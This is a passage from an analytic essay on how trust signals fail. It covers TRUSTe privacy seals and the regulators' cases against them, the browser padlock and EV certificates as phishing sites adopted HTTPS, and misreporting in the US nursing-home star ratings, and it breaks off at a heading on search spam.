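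Part of the reply concerned four companies that Edelman had named. Direct Revenue, which made advertising software that could install itself without consent, had left the programme. So had MaxMoolah, a "free gifts" site. When SiteAdvisor gave MaxMoolah an email address, that address received 485 emails a week. Edelman answered that TRUSTe had certified Direct Revenue for at least 8 months and MaxMoolah for at least 13, and that their practices had been bad all along. Webhancer, which made tracking software, kept its seal, but TRUSTe said the company would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

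In the fourth case, TRUSTe stated that it had never certified FunWebProducts and had listed it as a member through a database error. Edelman also found six closely related sites on the list. If all seven were among the 50 bad sites and none should have been on the list, the share of TRUSTe sites that were bad would drop from 5.4% to 4.7%, still nearly double the rate for other sites.

TRUSTe's best defence was that its seal didn't cover what SiteAdvisor measured. A member had to follow its own published privacy policy and give visitors notice and choice. SiteAdvisor measured how many emails a site sent, what software it offered and which sites it linked to, none of which TRUSTe or BBBOnLine restricted. Edelman replied that ordinary users don't know these rules and treat a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That is a fair reason for testing the seal as he did, but his result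 doesn't show how often TRUSTe's members broke their own privacy policies.

Edelman cites one smaller study of privacy itself. LaRose and Rifon, in *Your Privacy Is Assured – Of Being Invaded* (2002), scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of sites with seals allowed more invasive data collection than those of sites without. This agrees with Edelman's finding but does not depend on SiteAdvisor's data. That matters because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and his conclusion made its ratings look more useful than a rival source of advice.

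### Why a certifier may set a low bar

TRUSTe originally planned a more informative system. Connolly reports that the system had three icons to show how a site handled personal data, but no site wanted to display the worst one, and the icons looked too much alike. TRUSTe replaced them with a single seal. TRUSTe's chief executive later said that companies would not join if it required them to get users' active consent for every use of the users' data.

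A more general argument is that a certifier can make more money by revealing less. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier serving sellers who know the quality of their own goods does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

Suppose, for example, that the value of goods to buyers is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and only the seller knows it. If the certifier publishes exact values, it earns the most by charging $25. Sellers with goods worth more than $50 pay the fee, and the rest sell their goods uncertified for $25, their average value. Half of the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market.

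Now suppose the certifier gives a certificate to anyone who pays and publishes nothing else. If buyers assume that uncertified goods are worthless, a seller gets $50, the average value, with a certificate and nothing without one. Every seller will then pay almost $50 for a certificate. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about which goods are better. If some goods were harmful, certifying them would lower the price of all certified goods, so the certifier would have a reason to set a standard, but only a low one.

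Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. His model assumes that quality is fixed, a limit that *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out. Sellers who can choose their quality have no reason to improve it unless some information about it reaches buyers. Websites choose how they treat personal data, so a certifier that wanted better practices would have to reveal more than the model suggests.

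The model fits TRUSTe only in part. Edelman notes that TRUSTe's low standards match the prediction, but TRUSTe had competitors. In 2000 fewer than 3,000 of the hundreds of thousands of websites had a seal from one of the three main programmes, so visitors could hardly assume that a site without one was among the worst. The buyers in the model also understand exactly what a certificate is worth. The model can explain a seal that reveals very little, but not one that attracts the worse sites and still wins customers, because that requires buyers who make mistakes.

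Governments can bypass the certifier's incentives by making disclosure mandatory. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product has met a standard. EnergyGuide is mandatory for large appliances and gives the expected energy use and cost, so makers of wasteful appliances must publish their figures too.

### How a misleading seal can survive

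If everyone knew a seal was worthless, sites would stop paying for it and it would disappear. Edelman suggests two reasons this may not happen. Some users may learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that had it years ago. TRUSTe's early members included well-known companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had built. Other users may be naive and never learn.

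A privacy seal can be profitable even if it persuades only a few visitors. Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors a year and earns $5 from each person who registers. If the seal persuades one visitor in a hundred to register who otherwise wouldn't have, it brings in $5,000. A site that paid $1,000 for the seal would make a $4,000 profit.

A survey in August 2000 found that 69% of web users recognised the TRUSTe symbol and 55% said it increased their trust in a site. People don't always act as they say they would in surveys, but companies could test the seal's effect by showing it to only some visitors, and hundreds of companies renewed each year. They had reason to believe the seal influenced visitors, regardless of what it showed about their privacy practices.

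BBBOnLine, the seal with the better record, closed its privacy programme in July 2008, when it had about 700 members and TRUSTe had more than 2,000. Edelman thinks the programme probably closed because it had so few participants, and he doubts that its detailed checks could have worked for many more sites. The Better Business Bureau kept a separate "reliability" seal, whose roughly 50,000 members it checked less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the members of the privacy programme. Connolly found many sites still displaying the BBBOnLine privacy seal after the programme closed, and eBay's Australian site still showed a local seal that had been withdrawn six years earlier.

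### The regulators' cases against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (TRUSTe's legal name), alleges that TRUSTe said it recertified its members every year but skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleges that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it went on certifying sites whose privacy policies described it as a non-profit, in wording that TRUSTe had originally required.

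The FTC (2015) approved the final order 5–0. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and had to keep more detailed records of its programme for children's sites, but did not admit wrongdoing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) noted. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (2014), he added that most of the clients concerned had two-year contracts and were reviewed at renewal.

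The complaint did not concern how the sites treated their visitors, so it doesn't confirm that TRUSTe's members were worse than other sites. It does make decline after certification a more plausible part of the explanation, because a site that changed its practices soon after a review might have kept its seal for two years before its next review.

A later case in New York was more directly about the quality that a seal was supposed to represent. TRUSTe also certified that children's websites complied with the federal law on children's online privacy. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* reports that the state's attorney general found trackers that broke the law on the websites of two companies that had used this programme, Hasbro and Roblox. TRUSTe scanned its clients' sites for trackers, but the attorney general alleged that it left out most or all of the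 children's pages of its 32 customers (Hunton, 2017).

InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017) adds that when the scans did find trackers, TRUSTe accepted without checking its clients' assurances that these were lawful. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan more thoroughly. Its defence about what the seal covered could not apply here, because the programme's purpose was to check compliance with this law. Two companies are too few to estimate how common the problem was.

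### Later evidence on web seals

Security seals, which are meant to show that a site is safe from hackers, have had similar problems. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) compared what such seals claimed with what their providers did. In a later summary, Van Goethem (2015) describes "a real lack of thoroughness" in the providers' checks.

The study also found that a seal can be more useful to attackers than to customers. When a provider finds a weakness in a client's site, it usually gives the client a few days to fix it before hiding the seal. An ordinary visitor then sees a page without a seal, like millions of others, but an attacker who monitors sites with seals can notice when one disappears and know which site to attack without probing any of them.

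Consumers may also be learning to doubt seals. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 757 people. Participants were more sceptical when they thought a seal was unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility, and sceptical participants trusted the site less and felt less protected. The paper also cites a survey in which some consumers trusted a website less because it had a seal, which would have been the right reaction to TRUSTe's seal in 2006. Yet the paper reports that more sites are adopting seals, which usually cost $2,500 to $75,000 a year. The experiment measured what people believe about seals and did not test whether sites that have them now behave better than other sites.

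## The browser padlock

From the 1990s, web browsers showed a padlock beside a page's address when the connection to the site was secure. Many people took it to mean that the site was safe to deal with, much as they did a TRUSTe seal. The browser itself checked the connection on every visit, and when it showed the padlock, the connection was almost always secure. Even so, the padlock became nearly useless for telling honest sites from dishonest ones.

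### What the browser checks

When someone opens a page whose address begins with "https", the site's server sends the browser a certificate, a short file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The key is a long number that lets the browser confirm it has reached the right server. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, has signed the file. As the software magazine Increment explains, the browser checks the signature against a stored list of authorities and checks that the authority hasn't withdrawn the certificate. It also checks that the certificate hasn't expired and that the name matches the address. If these checks pass, the browser sets up an encrypted connection, which outsiders cannot read or alter.

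Before issuing a basic "domain-validated" certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It may ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site, then check that the file is there. A thief who has registered a domain can do this as easily as a bank can. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, wrote that such a certificate ties a key to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it". He heads the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which became the largest authority.

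Phishing sites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords and card numbers, can therefore have valid certificates. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018), published by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, describes a phisher who bought the domain onlinecheckdevice.live in January 2018 and immediately used it for a copy of PayPal's site that displayed the padlock. The connection was encrypted, so nobody else could read a password sent over it, but the phisher received any password entered on the site.

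### What the price used to do

For years the padlock helped to separate honest sites from phishing sites, even though no certificate authority was trying to judge honesty. The price of a certificate was probably part of the reason. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering one domain, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Installing it often took more than an hour. The price came to about 49 cents a day for a shop that stayed open all year, but would have come to $89 a day for a phishing site that was blocked after two days. The certificate was therefore cheaper per day for honest sites, and signalling theory requires a signal to be cheaper for better candidates.

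The price was never a complete barrier. GoDaddy sold certificates for $69, and StartCom had given them away for non-commercial use since 2011. Phishers also needed a padlock less when many honest sites didn't have one.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 with the aim of encrypting the whole web. Its certificates are free, and software handles the application, check and renewal, so hosting companies could give certificates to all their customers automatically. About half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a plug-in for cPanel, a program for managing rented web space, so a phisher who rented ordinary web space might get a padlock without asking for one. Browsers also began to warn visitors about pages without HTTPS, which gave every site, honest or not, another reason to switch.

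Let's Encrypt did what its founders wanted. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. ISRG, the non-profit that runs it, reported that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% to over 80% in four years.

### Phishing sites adopt HTTPS

Most figures for phishing sites come from PhishLabs, a company that sells protection against phishing. In the third quarter of 2017 it examined 54,631 phishing sites and recorded how many used HTTPS. APWG published the result, along with a PhishLabs manager's figure for a year earlier. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* reports more of the company's counts. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) Figures for later dates appear in The SSL Store's *58% of Phishing Websites Now Use HTTPS*, which repeats an APWG figure; PhishLabs' *Abuse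 of HTTPS on Nearly Three-Fourths of All Phishing Sites*; and APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2020*.

| Quarter | Phishing sites using HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2016 | under 3%, or about 5% | APWG; Anderson |
| Q3 2017 | almost 25% | APWG |
| Q1 2018 | 35% | Anderson |
| Q3 2018 | 49% | Anderson |
| Q1 2019 | 58% | The SSL Store |
| Q4 2019 | 74% | PhishLabs |
| Q2 2020 | 78% | APWG |

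Both values for 2016 trace back to PhishLabs, and it isn't clear why they differ. The company works for organisations that phishers target, so its sample may not represent all phishing. But sampling alone can't easily explain a rise from about one site in twenty to three in four.

Some of the rise needed no effort from phishers, because a page hidden on a hacked site gets the honest owner's padlock. PhishLabs found that nearly three-quarters of HTTPS phishing sites aimed at two heavily targeted brands in 2017 were on domains that phishers had registered, and the rest were on hacked sites. So most of these phishers had set up HTTPS on their own domains, though some may have got it from their hosting company by default.

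### What a padlock was worth in 2016 and 2019

The likelihood ratio also depends on the share of ordinary sites with HTTPS. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. About 60% of them had HTTPS in January 2016, 66% in February 2017 and 86% in January 2019. Linear interpolation between the first two figures gives roughly 63% for the third quarter of 2016.

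Suppose someone follows a link in an unexpected email and thinks the site is equally likely to be honest or a phishing site.

| | Q3 2016 | Early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sites with HTTPS | 63% | 86% |
| Phishing sites with HTTPS | 3–5% | 58% |
| Likelihood ratio of a padlock | 13–21 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a site with a padlock is honest | 93–95% | 60% |
| Chance that a site without one is honest | about 28% | about 25% |

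In 2016 the padlock was strong evidence that a site was honest, but by early 2019 it was only very weak evidence. It was weaker still a year later, when 78% of phishing sites used HTTPS. Even if every honest site had a padlock by then, honest sites would have been less than 1.3 times as likely as phishing sites to have one.

The sites in this sample are popular and long-lived, so 63% and 86% are probably too high for the web as a whole. But phishing sites usually imitate banks or payment services, and nearly all of those presumably had HTTPS already in 2016. The ratio's exact values depend on which sites are compared, but it falls sharply in each case. If the honest share was 100% at both dates, the ratio fell from at least 20 to 1.7.

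The last row of the table shows that a missing padlock was as good a warning in 2019 as in 2016, because legitimate sites without HTTPS had become rare too. But it applied to fewer phishing sites, since 42% of them lacked a padlock in 2019, compared with at least 95% in 2016.

### Whether authorities should have refused

Netcraft, an internet security company, argued that certificate authorities should reconsider their policy of leaving others to deal with fraud. In the first quarter of 2017, it blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates. Let's Encrypt and Comodo had issued 96% of those certificates. Netcraft thought this misuse was foreseeable and that software could prevent much of it.

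Aas had already argued that such checks would not work. An authority can't see what is on a site, and the content can change long after the certificate is issued. A phisher whom one authority turns down can go to another, so the checks are only as strict as those of the laxest authority. Once browsers expect HTTPS everywhere, refusing a certificate can also take an honest site offline, which gives authorities a power of censorship that Aas thought they shouldn't have. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites at first, but stopped in January 2019.

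Netcraft's numbers suggest that two certificate authorities could have hindered phishers considerably, at least for a while, by screening applicants. The numbers don't show how long phishers would have taken to move to a third authority. Screening also wouldn't have stopped phishing on hacked sites, whose owners had applied for their certificates honestly.

An authority that wants every site to be encrypted can't also keep the padlock as a mark of honest sites. If every site has a padlock, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't help visitors tell honest sites from fraudulent ones, however carefully the authority checks domains. The certificates were as accurate in 2019 as in 2015, and hundreds of millions of people gained protection from eavesdroppers. Some visitors lost a useful clue for spotting fraud, but the padlock had been useful for this only because certificates were expensive and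 many sites weren't encrypted. In *Let's Encrypt are enabling the bad guys, and why they should*, the security researcher Helme attributed much of the problem to the padlock having too many meanings.

### Certificates that named a company

Extended-validation (EV) certificates were supposed to show visitors whom they were dealing with. Before issuing one, the certificate authority checked which legal entity was behind the domain, which took days or weeks and cost more. Browsers then showed the entity's name and country next to the address, for example "PayPal, Inc. [US]".

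*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes several weaknesses in the checks, which were never meant to establish that a company was honest. One researcher got a certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified". Another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company and got a certificate in that name. Genuine names could also be confusing, since visitors to the budgeting site mint.com saw "Intuit Inc."

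Thompson and colleagues, who worked at Google, then tested whether the name affected what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from 1% of users of its main version, while another 1% served as a control group, with millions of users in each. If people relied on the name, those who didn't see it should have been more cautious. On sites with EV certificates, the form submission rate was 43.49% without the name and 43.45% with it. People accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their card details 55.9% of the time without it and 55.5% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Of the 20 most visited EV sites, only one had significantly fewer visits after correction for the number of comparisons.

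The clearest effect was on clicks. People opened the panel with details about the site on 0.25% of page loads when they could see the name and on 0.02% when they couldn't. Seeing the name hardly increased how often they used the panel after opening it, so many of these clicks may have been accidents.

The experiment imitated an attack in which a fake site looks like the real one except for the missing name. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a missing name might still prompt someone to look at an obviously wrong address, but their surveys give little reason to expect this. The researchers showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a PayPal or HSBC login page, sometimes with the wrong country beside the company's name. At most 8% in any group noticed, and the country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. In another survey, 85% of 1,180 people identified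 a page as Google's although its address ended in tinyurl.com.

Chrome moved the name into the details panel in version 77, in 2019. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* explains that the name didn't make people act more safely, took up space and could be confusing. It also concedes that no single study settles the matter. Callan (2019), in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, objected that EV certificates were a highly effective way to tell users whose site they were on. He worked for Sectigo, which sells certificates, but he had a point. The experiment measured only whether people reacted to the name, so it doesn't rule out that EV certificates were hard for phishers to get. If they were, a program that knew which name to expect could have used them to check a site, even though human visitors mostly didn't look at the name.

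### Chrome drops the padlock

People noticed the padlock but misunderstood it. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a 2021 survey of 1,880 American Chrome users by Google researchers. Only 11% thought the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protection, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing.

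The 11% comes from strict marking, which counted anyone who ticked both "the connection to the website is secure" and "the website is secure" as over-confident, though they may have meant the same thing by both. Even so, 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data. In a separate survey described by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 63% of 463 people believed they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% of the 463 were right.

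The Google survey also showed people a page from an unfamiliar online shop. With a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without an icon. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Survey answers may overstate how much attention people pay while shopping, but von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and others, in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of HTTPS.

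In May 2023 Chrome's security team announced that it would replace the padlock. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, so there was little reason to draw attention to the secure connection. The team also cited the 11% result and noted that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. The FBI and other organisations, it said, were warning people not to treat the padlock as a sign of safety.

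The team chose a "tune" icon, which people associate with settings, and scheduled it for Chrome 117 in September 2023. The padlock remained in the panel that the icon opens, next to the connection information. Chrome kept its warning for pages without HTTPS, which was the part of the old signal that had stayed most informative in the figures for 2016 and 2019.

A padlock can still help when the domain name shows who runs a site. The US National Science Foundation's page for *Let's Encrypt* has a banner explaining that a lock means the visitor has "safely connected to the .gov website". This is sound advice because only government bodies can register .gov names. Almost anyone can register a .com name, and APWG found that 53% of phishing domains in the third quarter of 2017 ended in .com.

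## Nursing-home star ratings

The US government's Five-Star rating of nursing homes combines many measurements into a score of one to five stars. Inspectors make some of the measurements and the homes report others themselves, so researchers can check one part of the rating against another.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency running the public health-insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, launched the rating in December 2008. The rating matters a good deal to the homes. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) cites an estimate that one-star homes' market share fell by 8% after the ratings came out, while five-star homes' share rose by more than 6%.

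### How CMS combines the parts

CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes the rating method. State inspectors visit each home unannounced about once a year and stay for several days. CMS turns the faults they find into penalty points. An isolated fault that could cause more than minimal harm adds 4 points, while a widespread one that puts residents in immediate danger normally adds at least 150. In each state, the 10% of homes with the best scores get five inspection stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest get two, three or four stars in equal numbers.

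The staffing rating uses three measures of nursing hours per resident and three of staff turnover. The quality-measure rating covers 15 clinical results. Ten come from the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment that the home's own staff complete for each resident, recording details such as serious falls, pressure ulcers and the use of antipsychotic drugs. The other five, such as hospital admissions, come from Medicare claims, the bills that hospitals and other providers send to the government.

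| Part | Who supplies the data | Effect on the overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | State inspectors | Sets the starting number of stars |
| Staffing | The home, from its payroll | Five stars add one, one star subtracts one |
| Quality measures | The home's staff (10 measures), Medicare claims (5) | Five stars add one, one star subtracts one |

The total can't go above five or below one, and a home with one inspection star can gain only one more from the other parts.

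A home with three stars for inspections, three for staffing and four for quality measures has an overall rating of three. If its quality-measure rating rises to five, its overall rating becomes four. A rise in the quality-measure rating from two to three, or from three to four, would leave the overall rating at three.

The extra star can depend on a single resident. Under the October 2022 cut-offs, a home needed 1,523 points out of 2,300 for five quality-measure stars. Suppose a home has 1,510 points and 100 long-stay residents, two of whom had a fall with a major injury in the past year. That 2% rate earns 80 points. If the staff record only one of the falls, the rate drops to 1% and earns 100 points. The home now has 1,530 points, which gives it five stars for quality measures and four stars overall. Preventing one of the falls would have had the same effect on the rating, but would have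 taken more work than leaving it out of the records.

### Looking for inflation in California

Han and colleagues studied 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013, when homes reported their own staffing and quality measures. The share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, and the share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%. Inspection ratings barely changed, but CMS grades inspections on a curve, so their distribution would stay the same even if every home improved.

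Homes had a financial reason to want more stars. Three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, compared with $16.88 for five-star homes. Han and colleagues found that homes with more to gain from extra stars gained more of them, but this partly follows from the rating formula. A home with five inspection stars can't rise, so it has nothing to gain, while one with three has the most to gain and can rise by two.

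They also found a correlation of only about 0.2 between self-reported ratings and inspection ratings in the same year, and −0.09 between self-reports and the next year's inspection. Inspectors also look at kitchens and residents' rights, so a weak correlation could mean that the two ratings measure different things.

Complaints to the state health department are a better test. Among homes with five stars overall, those with five inspection stars averaged 2.4 complaints, while those with three inspection stars averaged 4.1, close to the 4.6 average for homes with three stars both on inspection and overall. A family that saw only the overall rating could not have told the two groups of five-star homes apart.

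Self-reported ratings seem to have carried some information, though less than the stars implied. Han and colleagues conclude that the extra stars didn't reflect better service, but their figures show an exception among homes with four inspection stars. Those that rose to five stars overall averaged 2.8 complaints, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 for those that didn't rise, a statistically significant difference. Over the whole sample, homes whose self-reported ratings averaged five stars had about half as many complaints as those at the bottom.

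To estimate how many homes were inflating their ratings, Han and colleagues identified an "honest" group of homes that had few complaints and whose self-reports had not raised their overall rating. They used this group to predict the highest rating each other home could plausibly reach, given its size, ownership and similar traits. Of 3,033 yearly records from the other homes, 184 (6%) exceeded a strict limit and 379 (12.5%) exceeded a looser one. *Winning at All Costs* (2018), the journal version, gives a figure of 6% to 8.5% of homes, according to Chief Healthcare Executive.

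These percentages are a rough guide to which homes to audit, but they don't reliably show how many cheated. No home in the honest group had gained a star from its self-reports, so the model had no examples of homes that earned one honestly. It could flag a home that hired enough nurses to deserve five stars for staffing, and would probably miss one that exaggerated a little.

### The New York Times investigation

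In March 2021 the New York Times published an investigation by Jessica Silver-Greenberg and Robert Gebeloff, *Maggots, Rape and Yet Five Stars*. According to the findings quoted by GoldenCare, much of the information homes sent to CMS was wrong, almost always in the homes' favour. Some homes counted employees who were on vacation, and homes frequently understated how many residents took antipsychotic drugs.

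The Times also found that homes with five stars for quality measures were nearly as likely to fail an inspection as to do very well in one. Across all homes, twice as many get one inspection star as get five. If "fail" means one star and "do very well" means five, homes with five stars for quality measures would have been about twice as likely to fail as to do very well if the self-reports were worthless. On that reading, the finding points to a modest positive relationship, much as the Californian complaints do.

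The Week's *Why COVID-19 deaths were reportedly nearly as likely in 5-star nursing homes* reports that residents of homes with a five-star overall rating were roughly as likely to die of Covid-19 as residents of one-star homes. Deaths also depended on how widely the virus was spreading nearby, so this comparison doesn't measure quality of care alone, but the stars did little to help families choose a safe home during the pandemic.

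In December 2021 the Times reported that the ratings data omitted more than 2,700 dangerous incidents, according to the First Amendment Coalition. A writer in the trade publication McKnight's had dismissed the newspaper's March investigation as sloppy and argued that the Times misunderstood the rating system.

### Falls that only the hospital recorded

When a nursing-home resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the hospital sends Medicare a bill that lists the injury and its cause. The nursing home must also record the fall in a discharge assessment. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), checked the homes' self-reports by matching the two sets of records for July 2022 to June 2023. It found 42,236 such falls, of which the homes had failed to report 18,369.

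The check followed a similar one in 2023, which found that home health agencies had failed to report 55% of serious falls, according to an HHS OIG webinar (2026). An earlier University of Chicago study had found that nursing homes reported only 57.5% of falls that led to hospital stays, according to McKnight's *Why is the OIG auditing the accuracy of falls data from MDS*.

Homes with the lowest published fall rates, 2% or less, left out almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital records, compared with about a third for homes with published rates of 5% or more. HHS OIG concludes that low published rates are probably due to missing reports and not to fewer falls, but this may go too far, because homes with low published rates could also have fewer falls. Suppose one home publishes a rate of 1.5% and reports a third of its falls, while another publishes 6% and reports two-thirds. Their true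 rates would be 4.5% and 9%, so the first home's rate would be half the second's instead of a quarter. Actual published rates can't be corrected this simply because they cover some falls that the hospital data don't. The share of falls reported also varies among homes within each group. One five-star home in New York had 13 serious falls, reported three of them, and published a rate of 1.3%.

The 43% also overstates the error in the star rating, which uses only falls among long-stay residents. Homes failed to report 27% of the falls in that group, compared with 54% among residents who stayed 100 days or less. If homes were hiding falls mainly to gain stars, they would have more reason to hide the long-stay ones. The pattern suggests that poor record-keeping explains a good part of the underreporting. Some homes may not have known how serious an injury was when the resident left, although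 CMS expects them to update the assessment once they find out. HHS OIG did not investigate why homes left falls out.

For-profit homes failed to report 45% of falls and government-owned homes 33%. The unreported share varied much more by state, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. Such variation damages a measure even when it comes from careless record-keeping rather than gaming. But the share hardly varied by overall star rating, at 43% for one-star homes and 45% for five-star homes.

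### When CMS changed the source of the data

In the period that Han and colleagues studied, homes reported their staffing around the time of an inspection. In 2018 CMS began to base the staffing rating on payroll records, which homes submit every quarter and CMS can audit. The change resembles a natural experiment because it applied to every home, honest or not. If a home's staffing rating fell after the switch, exaggeration in its earlier reports would be an obvious possible explanation.

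But a fall could have other causes. Suppose a home had reported 4.2 hours of nursing per resident per day, and its payroll records then showed 3.7. On the scale in the 2023 guide, its points for total nursing hours would fall from 80 to 60. The home may have invented the missing half-hour. It may have arranged extra shifts around the inspection, making its report accurate for those days but misleading about the rest of the year. Or it may have cut staff since its last report. Every home switched to payroll data, so no comparison group remained on the old system to show how much staffing was changing anyway.

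The ratings could also have stayed the same despite widespread exaggeration. CMS now gives points for nursing hours according to a home's place in the national distribution. Under such a rule, if every home had overstated its hours by 10% and CMS had reset the cut-offs for the payroll data, no home's points would have changed. A reshuffling of the ratings can suggest which homes exaggerated more than others, but it can't show how much homes exaggerated overall.

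A later change gives a cleaner comparison because CMS published the result under the old and new methods. One quality measure is the share of long-stay residents who get antipsychotic drugs, which homes can use to sedate difficult residents. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, so a false diagnosis improves a home's score. From January 2026, CMS added insurance claims to the homes' own assessments. This raised the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%, according to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025).

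Misreporting does not explain all of this gap. The assessment covers only the previous seven days, so an honest home could miss a drug that a resident took earlier in the stay. The new measure's January data also wrongly included some residents with a history of schizophrenia, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* from AHCA/NCAL, the nursing homes' trade association. CMS corrected this in April 2026 and said the effect on ratings was small.

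Homes can still exaggerate their staffing when they report it from payroll records. These records show whom a home paid, but those people may not have been looking after residents, and the Times found homes counting staff on vacation three years after the switch to payroll data. CMS therefore gives one staffing star to homes that send no data or whose audits reveal large discrepancies. It also gives one star to homes that had no registered nurse on four or more days in a quarter, so homes risk a lower rating if they report such days truthfully.

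### What the stars still predict

The hospital data that exposed the missing reports also provide evidence for the rating. Homes with fewer stars had significantly higher rates of serious falls, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary of the inspector general's companion study. A home can't lower this rate by leaving a fall out of its assessment, because the count comes from hospital bills. The rating therefore still gives families choosing a home some information about the risk, though the comparison doesn't prove that better-rated homes prevent more falls, since their residents may be healthier to begin with.

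Inspections probably account for much of this. In California, homes with one star both for inspections and overall averaged 8.0 complaints, over three times as many as homes with five stars for both. Staffing probably contributes too. The companion study found more serious falls in homes with fewer nursing hours, and CMS cites research that links higher staffing to better care.

Homes that hire nurses to gain a star are therefore probably improving their care, although they may neglect what the rating leaves out. HHS OIG likewise cites research showing that prevention programmes reduce falls. Han and colleagues accept that some of the Californian homes made real improvements, but their method could not separate these from exaggeration, so it remains unknown how much of the rise in ratings reflected better care.

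### The rules in 2026

CMS still starts from the inspection rating, but it has made extra stars harder to get. Until July 2022, a home could gain a star with a four-star staffing rating, but it now needs a five-star staffing rating. Since January 2023, CMS has cut the quality-measure rating to one star for six months at homes where audits find wrong schizophrenia diagnoses, which lowers their overall rating by one star.

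The pandemic and a flat budget left a backlog of inspections, and some ratings relied on visits more than 45 months old. In July 2025 CMS dropped the third-most-recent regular inspection from the calculation. The latest inspection and the past year's complaint findings now count for 75% of the calculation and older results for 25%. CMS expected about 80% of homes to keep the same inspection rating.

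In July 2026 CMS raised the cut-offs for quality-measure stars by half the average improvement in scores since January 2025, as AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* reports. If the average home gained 40 points, the cut-offs rose by 20. This slows the inflation of ratings, but the cut-offs rise by the same amount whether scores improved through better care or better-looking paperwork. An honest home whose care stayed the same could lose a star because other homes had exaggerated.

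Homes still report their own falls. CMS has begun to audit a sample of assessments and is developing a measure that also uses insurance claims. Its expert panel split evenly over how to use the claims. One option would count a fall as serious if the home recorded it as minor but the claims showed a major injury. The other would also count falls that appear in the claims but that the home never recorded. HHS OIG lists both its recommendations as not yet implemented and expects an update in January 2027. Medicare also plans to tie part of its payments to the fall rate, which will give homes another reason to leave falls unreported.

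## Search rankings and product-review spam

CMS publishes its star-rating formula, so a nursing home can calculate in advance how another half-hour of nursing would affect its rating. Search engines keep their formulas secret and change them often, but a website's owner can alter a page, see whether it moves up the results, and try again. This practice is called search engine optimisation (SEO). Not all of it is gaming, since a clear title on a clinic's page helps patients find it. *Web Spam Taxonomy* uses "spamming" only for actions meant to raise a page's rank without improving its true value.

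### Engines that counted words

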